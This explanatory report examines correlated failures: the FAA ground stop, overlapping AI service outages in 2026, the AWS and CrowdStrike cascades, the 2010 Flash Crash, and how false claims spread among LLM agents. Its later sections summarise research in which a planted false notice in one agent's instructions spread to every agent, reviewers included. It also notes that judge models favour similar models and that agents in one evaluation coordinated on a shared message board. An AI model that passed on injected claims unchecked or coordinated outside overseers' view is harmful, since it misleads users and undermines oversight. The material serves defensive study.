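The flood of messages made communications and radar data unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude between airports. Some approach and departure facilities also had trouble. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The backup lines offered limited protection because the same flood could disrupt them too.

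A failure in Dallas in September 2025 had already shown that a nominal backup may provide little protection. Flights at the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines said the FAA told it that two cut fibre cables had interrupted both the primary and secondary data paths. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA faulted L3Harris for not ensuring that the backups worked.

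In November, L3Harris blocked all traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. The FAA then considered the network stable enough for flights to resume. This suggests that the new routers were causing the overload and that it could not sustain itself without them. The evidence is not conclusive because both measures were taken during the same emergency and the FAA has not published a detailed sequence.

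### The ground stop as graceful degradation

Accounts differ on how much the controllers lost. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes a complete shutdown, but the FAA reported that some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout. Bedford also described instability rather than a total loss. The danger was that controllers could not be sure which signals would still be working a minute later.

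At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA ordered a ground stop, which bars aircraft from taking off. It lasted until 8.15 p.m. and was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the decision. At that point the FAA knew the network was overloaded, but not why.

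Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers had to keep them apart until they landed. The ground stop delayed departures so that controllers could concentrate on this work. The FAA exempted critical military, police and emergency flights. Controllers and pilots used the radios and radar that still worked to land the airborne aircraft safely, and each landing reduced the demand on that equipment.

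This was graceful degradation, achieved by load shedding. It worked because the FAA could stop new demand with a single order, and the existing demand would then disappear by itself within hours. Microsoft had a harder task because its customers' programs kept trying to connect and more mail built up every hour the service was down.

The ground stop was safe but expensive. Military Aerospace reports that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day. It also cites the flight-tracking company FlightAware, which counted 9,132 cancellations and about 7,030 delays. Some of the cancellations in FlightAware's count did not result directly from the ground stop, so neither figure measures its effect exactly. Some passengers were stranded for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities when flying resumed.

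### Whether the week's outages had a common cause

Other large organisations also had failures that week. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists them with the causes that were known by 18 November:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | Defect in a July fix |
| 13 November | Workday | Business software at more than 10,000 companies | Unintended link between a disaster-recovery system and live databases |
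| 13 November | FAA | Air traffic communications | Overloaded routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Aircraft weights and other data that pilots need for departure | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logins and payments | Software bug in the bank's own systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | Internal update |

The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* also counted six failures, but it listed the hotel company Marriott and NSANet, a classified network of the US National Security Agency, instead of Workday and United. The agency attributed its trouble to scheduled maintenance.

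Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the failures were not a cyberattack or the coordinated action of a state, and that many institutions were patching and upgrading old systems. Duffy said that SMART, the FAA's new AI tool for managing air traffic, had played no part in the ground stop. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes of its outage.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, questioned how organisations could rule out an attack while admitting that they did not know the cause. His objection was reasonable at the time, as Duffy said four days after the ground stop that the root cause was still unclear. It is weaker against Microsoft's final report, in which the company identifies a specific defect and explains how it stopped the servers, and against the later findings about the FAA's routers. The objection still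 applies to the organisations that have published only a sentence or two.

T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested that the failed systems shared a supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought a common agent very unlikely but did not rule it out. Kerravala concluded that the outages were unrelated as far as anyone could tell.

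Whether six failures in a week are improbable depends on how many there usually are, and Marlin gave no figure for that. If outages of this size happen independently at an average rate of one a week, six or more would occur in about one week in 1,700, or less than once every thirty years. If the average is two a week, six or more would occur in about one week in 60, or roughly every fourteen months.

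The count also depends on who compiles it. The two lists of six failures have only four in common, so together they contain eight. Reporters who have just covered a worldwide email outage and a nationwide ground stop are more likely to notice trouble at a hotel company, which makes any cluster look denser than it would have in a quieter month.

The known causes give little support to the idea that a single shared component caused the outages. A defect in Microsoft's gateway cannot explain why a router in Arkansas flooded a different network. NSANet does not connect to the public internet, so an online service used by all the others is very unlikely to have brought it down directly. A common supplier could still have delivered the same faulty product to several of them. Some investigations are incomplete, and the short explanations from Apple and JPMorgan Chase do not rule this out.

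Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for a less direct connection. He said AI can now find weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, which forces companies and agencies to patch them all at once and strains the systems more than they can bear. This is close to Clayton's explanation, except that Warner blames AI for the hurry. If he is right, the outages were a kind of common-mode failure in which the shared condition was pressure on the people who maintain the systems.

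Several of the failures followed deliberate changes, which is consistent with Warner's argument, but the available evidence does not connect those changes to weaknesses that AI had found. Engineers change large systems constantly. The FAA was replacing routers under a long modernisation programme, and the technician in El Dorado had waited more than three weeks between his two attempts.

Microsoft is under some of the pressure that Warner describes. In one of the memos after the outage, Jason Henderson, who leads Microsoft 365's core engineering, set a goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. One recent fix had taken five to six days. The July change had reached the servers over several weeks, and even that was too fast to reveal a defect that appeared only under an unusual load. A one-hour deployment would also remove the time engineers now have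 to notice defects that appear within a day or two.

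## ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026: what AI services share

On 3 September 2026, three competing AI services failed within 90 minutes of each other. Anthropic's Claude began returning errors first, SpaceXAI's Grok went down seven minutes later, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed. News reports did not confirm a common cause. The evidence suggests that Claude and Grok may have lost computing capacity in the same city, while ChatGPT probably had a separate fault.

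### The morning in one time zone

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (both 2026) preserve the notices that Anthropic and OpenAI posted. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and WIRED supply most of the other times. All times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time.

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Claude's errors begin |
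| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 13:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| 15:17 | OpenAI has a fix in place, according to its spokesperson |
| 15:25 | Most Claude models have recovered, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have not |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI marks Grok's outage as resolved |

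How long all three were down together depends on when ChatGPT recovered. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's errors. If OpenAI's fix worked fully at 15:17, the overlap was 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors at OpenAI, which could explain why the company kept its incident open longer.

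Google's Gemini may not have failed. Users reported trouble with it, but Google never confirmed an outage, according to Schoon (2026) in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*.

### Who rents computers in Memphis

SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". The company did not name the partners or explain what went wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

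In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* puts the power available to the site's computers at 340 megawatts. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the rent is $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to raise usage limits for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, so a failure at Colossus 1 could affect Claude's users directly.

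Google, Reflection AI and Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, also rent from SpaceX, according to ZURB's *SpaceX now rents AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The article does not list OpenAI.

However, Claude and Grok may not have been running in the same building. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had moved its training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1. Musk was referring to training, so Grok may still have answered users from Colossus 1. Anthropic has also used Colossus 2 since June, according to Epoch AI, so the apology could refer to either site.

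A day after the outages, none of the three companies had published a detailed explanation, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident. Anthropic called its failure an infrastructure issue without naming a supplier.

### A shared site, a rush of users or chance

A shared site would explain why Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart. Claude's errors began first, but a fault in Memphis is still possible because two companies monitoring the same fault may date it differently. Claude also recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic could have moved work from Memphis to the computers it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or Claude's fault could have been unrelated to Grok's and ended earlier. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "overloaded" errors, which would fit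 a loss of capacity, but the mention comes from a machine-written summary.

Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its error rates for each data centre. If the errors began in Memphis and spread only as traffic moved elsewhere, the shared site was the cause. If they began everywhere at once, a fault in Anthropic's own software or network was more likely.

A shared site is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's failure, which began 73 minutes after Grok's. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some users on X suggested people had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it when Claude and Grok failed. That would make the outage a cascade, and the order of events fits. But OpenAI's spokesperson reported a fix at 15:17, when Grok was still down and several Claude models had yet to recover, so a rush of users should still have been under way.

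A routing mistake can also cause an outage without extra users. In an earlier incident, OpenAI changed its routing settings and accidentally sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, which made ChatGPT unavailable for about 40 minutes. The two causes can combine, because extra users may turn a tolerable routing mistake into an outage. OpenAI's traffic logs would show whether demand rose after 13:23, and its change records would show whether engineers altered the routing to handle the extra users.

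No large internet supplier is known to have caused all three failures. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and the network company Cloudflare reported no major outages that morning. OpenAI (2026) attributed an earlier outage, on 23 July, to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI blamed a supplier then but mentioned none in September, which is weak evidence that the routing error was its own.

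It is hard to judge whether simultaneous outages are due to chance without knowing how often these services fail. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four AI apps had a combined 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counts a day as high disruption when user reports exceed ten times the service's median. On average, each app had one about every seven days. If two apps failed independently at that rate, both would have a high-disruption day on the same date about once in fifty days.

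Failures in the same hour are much rarer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and Claude for about thirteen. If ChatGPT's outages last two hours each, Claude's last three, and the two are independent, a ChatGPT outage would begin during a Claude outage about once in ten years. With the same total downtime but outages half as long, this would happen about once in five years. Such overlaps are probably more frequent in practice, because engineers make more changes, and users send more requests, during American working hours.

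Under the same assumptions, Claude has about eighteen outages a year, so the chance that one begins within seven minutes of the start of a Grok outage is about 1 in 2,000. This figure makes the timing look somewhat more unlikely than it was, because people noticed the seven-minute gap only afterwards. Even so, chance is a much weaker explanation for the timing of the outages at Claude and Grok, which have a known connection in Memphis, than for the timing of ChatGPT's.

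Cursor's trouble is easier to explain, because the company attributed it to the problems at Grok and Claude, whose models its tool uses. This dependency was one-way. Cursor may also have been exposed to the same fault through Colossus, which it had an agreement to use for computing.

### A cascade inside Amazon's cloud

The causes of an October 2025 failure at AWS, the largest cloud provider, are much better documented. Amazon's report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), describes how one missing address disrupted a whole region for more than fourteen hours.

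DynamoDB is a database that AWS customers use and other AWS services need. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical internet addresses. Amazon had automated the upkeep of DynamoDB's addresses. One program regularly drew up a plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program applied the plans independently, so that updates could continue if one failed.

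On 20 October, one copy fell far behind and was still applying an old plan when another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one. Moments later, the clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand. The spare copies had protected the system if one copy stopped, but they also made it possible for two copies to interfere with each other.

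The DynamoDB database became unreachable at 06:48 UTC, and engineers restored its address at 09:25. By then the fault had reached EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it needs DynamoDB to renew. Many leases had expired by the time the database returned. EC2 tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue.

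Amazon calls this self-sustaining overload "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting some of the servers that managed the leases. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 also involved a self-sustaining overload.

Customers could then start new virtual machines, but their network settings arrived late, so health checks failed on machines that were otherwise sound. Load balancers repeatedly removed these machines and put them back. At 16:36 UTC, engineers switched off the automatic failover that was removing usable capacity. The disruption ended at 21:20, nearly twelve hours after engineers had restored the database's address.

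The AI search engine Perplexity was among the many services that went down. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies, although updates between regions were delayed. The division into regions therefore contained much of the damage. Amazon switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide while it worked on a fix.

### A common defect in 8.5 million computers

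The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 affected far more machines but did not spread from one to another. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent a file listing suspicious behaviour for the software to detect.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required the software to examine 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

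Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because the crashed machines included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The crashes did not spread from one computer to another. A company could lose both its main server and its spare if each had received the file, while a computer that was switched off at the time could avoid the crash.

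CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the fix. Staff had to restart them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. The failures cascaded through organisations that depended on those computers. At Delta Air Lines, the system that assigns crews to flights could not keep up with the changes, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

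The two failures also needed different defences. Amazon's engineers had to stop one service from overloading the next. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a small group of computers first, since the defect appeared almost immediately. That precaution would have helped less with Microsoft's July 2026 defect, which stayed hidden for months.

### When different models make the same mistake

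AI services can also fail together even when every server is working. This can happen under algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones. If several banks rely on one model to detect fraud, a type of fraud that the model misses gets past all of them.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their mathematical model, firms hire from the same applicants and rank them with either a shared algorithm or independent human judgement. Each firm has a reason to use the algorithm if it is more accurate than the firm's own staff. Yet the firms together can end up with worse employees than if each had judged for itself, because the second firm to choose gets no new information from a ranking the first has already used.

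Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly, and a company accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on 2.8 per cent of questions. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent, the same as a single model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of test results and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options in a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

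Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A customer who chooses the two best models may therefore get less diversity than one who chooses a strong model and a weaker one.

The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, not all questions. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because writers of multiple-choice tests include plausible wrong options, and human candidates often choose the same ones.

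Mistakes in the tests can also inflate the correlation. Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. This affects the best models most, because they make fewer real errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It too found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's may therefore miss some of the errors it most needs to catch. Both studies predate the models that failed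 in September 2026, so they do not show how similar those models are.

### How concentrated the supply is

Three companies supply most of the world's cloud computing. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had about 29 per cent of the market, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated a similar combined share, 60 per cent, for the computing behind AI agents.

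Market shares can hide dependencies between competitors. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. A customer who pays for both Claude and Grok may therefore still depend on one company's data centers. Cursor's customers are also tied to SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

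Some of these dependencies are contractual. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity without any technical fault.

Individual sites are also growing. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by mid-2026, about a quarter of it at Colossus 1 if SpaceX and Epoch AI measure capacity in the same way. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 gigawatts when its third building is complete, with more than six times the computing power of Colossus 1. A failure that stopped the entire completed site would remove more capacity than all of SpaceX's data centres had in mid-2026.

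## The 2010 Flash Crash and failures among interacting AI agents

A group of programs can fail while every computer is running normally, because each program reacts to what the others do. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading in the United States drove share prices down within minutes. Engineers now build groups of AI agents that pass work to one another, and experiments published in 2026 measured how far a single error spreads through such a group.

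### A sale that followed the volume

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The regulators did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed.

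The company used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, because some of the trades were manual and the automated ones were also based on price and time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

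A simple model shows how strong this feedback loop could become. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times within that minute. If the program's sales settle at a steady rate s, then

s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09h)

When B is 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each one changes hands once, about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about eleven times, sales never reach a steady rate and keep accelerating until the program has nothing left to sell.

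In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume". Almost nobody wanted to keep the contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in about fifteen seconds.

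### From futures to shares

Some traders make money by keeping related prices in line. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought futures and sold the shares, or funds that held them, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) found that between 2:45 and 2:50 futures volume, adjusted for contract size, rose to eight times that of the largest such fund, and took this as a sign that futures were leading shares. Volume alone cannot establish that, but the order of events in the regulators' account also suggests it.

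Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved too far. Each firm had good reason to, since a sudden fall might mean its data was wrong. But when many of them stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell were then filled at stub quotes, which were offers to buy at absurd prices, such as one cent, that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

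The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It finished the day down 347 points.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME, the exchange that runs the market, had designed it to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another. These orders sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, according to the Senate testimony of CME's chairman, Duffy (2010).

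CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports this, although a pause triggered only by an extreme fall will sometimes come before a recovery that would have happened anyway. CME's markets had 77 such pauses in 2010, eight of them in contracts based on share prices.

The timing of the sale is stronger evidence. CME Group pointed out that the fund company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The sale, the suspected trigger, therefore continued after the crash had ended. It was not enough on its own to keep prices falling, so buyers had to be missing as well. The self-sustaining overload at Microsoft was different because it continued after its triggers had gone.

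The pause did not protect the share market, where some prices kept falling for several minutes after futures began to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges that had not. CME Group called for similar pauses across markets. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules to pause trading on all exchanges for five minutes in any large company's shares if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

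Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, under a later version of the rule, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Dealers then struggled to value funds because they could not trade some of the shares those funds held.

### The dispute over the cause

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and the regulators' figures support him. By 2:45 the fund company, Waddell & Reed, had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 sold by all investors who were not simply trading in and out. The company had made a similar point in May, when it described itself as one of possibly 250 investors who were trading.

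CME Group defended the sale as a legitimate hedge that followed normal market practice. It ran the market where the crash began, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported doubts about the hot-potato explanation. The same firms did trade rapidly with each other, but this could have been a result of the lack of buyers as well as a cause of the fall.

The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that orders had become so one-sided in the hours before the crash that firms quoting prices were likely to lose money and withdraw. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that the measure used to detect these one-sided orders peaked after the crash and mostly tracked trading volume. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen placed more weight on the traders who link the prices of futures and shares, whose activity broke down shortly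 before the steepest fall.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year. CME's review, which Duffy described two weeks after the crash, had found no evidence of improper trading. Sarao may have helped drive some buyers away, but he is unlikely to have been the immediate trigger because he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall.

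These explanations differ mainly on what started the fall. It became so steep because offers to buy disappeared faster than people could replace them, and the explanations are largely compatible on this point.

### How agents come to accept a false statement

Suppose one AI agent collects travel information and wrongly notes that a museum is closed on Tuesdays. A second agent moves the visit to Wednesday, and a third buys Wednesday tickets. A fourth reviews the plan and approves it because the dates match. None of the last three checks the opening hours. If the agents keep shared notes, the next traveller's plan will start with the same mistake.

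*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the steps in general terms. Agents treat what other agents write as established, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and agents store unchecked claims for reuse. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes between receiving a claim, using it, passing it on and explicitly correcting it. The distinction matters because an agent that repeats a claim to reject it has not spread the error.

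In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one false notice could spread through groups of agents built with six widely used frameworks. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain, two had a central supervisor, and two let the agents share messages freely. The researchers added the notice to the instructions of the agent that started the work. It was a plausible but outdated statement about where some data had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, including, in some groups, agents whose job was to review the others' work.

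In groups with a supervisor, how far a false notice spread depended heavily on which agent received it first. A notice given to the supervisor reached every agent, while one given to an ordinary worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A supervisor can therefore stop a worker's error from spreading, but it also passes its own errors to everyone.

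Xie and colleagues fitted a model to these results. If k agents that already accept the claim send messages to another agent, the chance that it accepts the claim in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)^k

where β is the chance that one such message succeeds. For freely communicating groups they estimated β at 0.37. One message then has a 37 per cent chance of success, three have 75 per cent and five have 90 per cent. An agent that had accepted the claim dropped it in only about one round in forty. The formula counts each repetition as a separate chance to persuade, even though all of them may go back to the same original mistake.

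The researchers' diagrams listed every connection between the agents, but real groups of agents may find other connections. For example, METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through a shared message board in July 2026.

The 100 per cent figure depends on how the error entered. Xie and colleagues had put the notice in an agent's instructions, which it had little reason to question. When they inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one chain framework working on logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the result in 46.7 per cent of runs. Claims that appeared authoritative spread much more often than bare ones.

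Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that a chain of agents can also reduce errors. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using models from three developers. The agents wrote about familiar subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers planted no errors in this part of the study, so the models made all the mistakes themselves.

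In the three-agent chains, errors did not build up from one agent to the next. The average score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first answer and the last, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score for unsupported or false content depends partly on how closely the wording matches a set of reference facts, so it isn't the share of statements that were false. Later answers may have scored better because they were more cautious or more like a textbook.

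An error is more likely to spread when later agents have no other source for the information, which helps explain why the two experiments appear to contradict each other. A model was probably trained on many descriptions of photosynthesis, so it can recognise a mistake on the subject without help. But its training cannot cover where a particular company moved its data last week.

### When checking stops the error

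Xie and colleagues also built a checker that divides each message between agents into separate claims. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed facts and returns those that contradict them to the sender for correction. It can forward the remaining claims marked as unverified or look for evidence first. They compared the checker with agents that reviewed their own work and with an existing tool that checked whole messages. Most test runs used false claims made to look authoritative.

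| Method | Final result free of the planted error | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tool judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim checker, no search for evidence | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checker, evidence sought for influential agents' claims | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checker, evidence sought for all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

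A token is a short piece of text, and the number of tokens is a rough measure of cost. The strictest setting cost nearly three times as much as the lightest for a gain of five percentage points. The tool that judged whole messages kept most results free of the error, but usually by stopping the work, which a company would miss if it counted only the errors it had prevented.

Finding the error did little by itself. When Xie and colleagues left the checker running but prevented it from blocking claims or sending them back, only 3.1 per cent of runs stayed free of the error, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence.

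The researchers had also built a store of facts for the checker to consult, which a real checker may not have. In the museum example, the reviewing agent fails because it compares the plan with tickets that came from the same mistake. An agent that opens the museum's website can catch the error if the site is correct and the agent can stop the booking. Using a different model for the review may help too, although strong models often make the same mistakes.

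### Trading programs and agents compared

The trading programs reacted to prices and volumes that all of them could see, while AI agents react to messages, which can contain false statements that other agents then repeat. When a share becomes too cheap, someone has a reason to buy it, which corrects the price. But an agent usually has no reason to question another agent's claim unless its designer has told it to.

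Agents are also slower. The steepest part of the Flash Crash took about fifteen seconds, too little time for a person to understand it and act. The undefended runs that Xie and colleagues timed took about forty seconds on average. Longer tasks may give a person more time to step in, but only if something draws attention to the error, and there is little sign of trouble when the agents all agree.

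Similar design increases the danger in both settings. In 2010, many firms had independently given their trading programs similar rules for when to stop. Groups of AI agents often run on one model, so an argument that persuades the first agent may persuade the rest. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that shared models and synchronised automation could spread failures between power, water and other essential services through routes that a map of their physical connections would not show. They based their framework on existing literature and did not measure how often this happens.

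The largest difference is that a pause does less for AI agents than it did for the futures market. Five seconds were enough there because the companies in the index were worth about as much as before, and buyers only needed time to return. Pausing agents does not remove a false statement from their notes, so they will continue from it when they restart. Correcting the error later also leaves more work to repair. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, correcting it at the second step left one round of work based on it, while waiting until the sixth left 3.9 rounds on average. Xing and Lin (2025) therefore propose in *Looking Forward* to combine signals that interrupt agents with a way to return to an earlier safe state, though they have not tested the combination.

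Some agents also can't stop safely in the middle of a task. An agent drafting a report can wait, but one that has cancelled a patient's old prescription without yet issuing the new one should finish or undo the change first. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting in advance what an agent may do and requiring a person's approval for some actions, which makes an interruption less likely to leave something dangerous half done.

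Results from small groups of agents do not show how agents would behave at global scale. Jamshidi and colleagues' main results come from chains of two or three agents, and Xie and colleagues followed one planted error through groups whose connections they fixed in advance. Among millions of agents belonging to different companies, most errors might stop at company boundaries, because one firm's agents normally cannot read another's notes. But agents everywhere might repeat the same error if they all relied on the same web page. Researchers could begin to study this by tracing false claims that arise in actual use as they pass between different organisations' agents.

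## AI data centres and robotaxis on a failing power grid

Data centres protect themselves from trouble on the power grid by switching to their own batteries and generators. On 10 July 2024, so many in Northern Virginia switched at once that the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, a loss its operators had not expected.

### Six dips in eighty-two seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's power grids, investigated the event. According to its January 2025 report, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the event began at about 7 p.m. when a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault.

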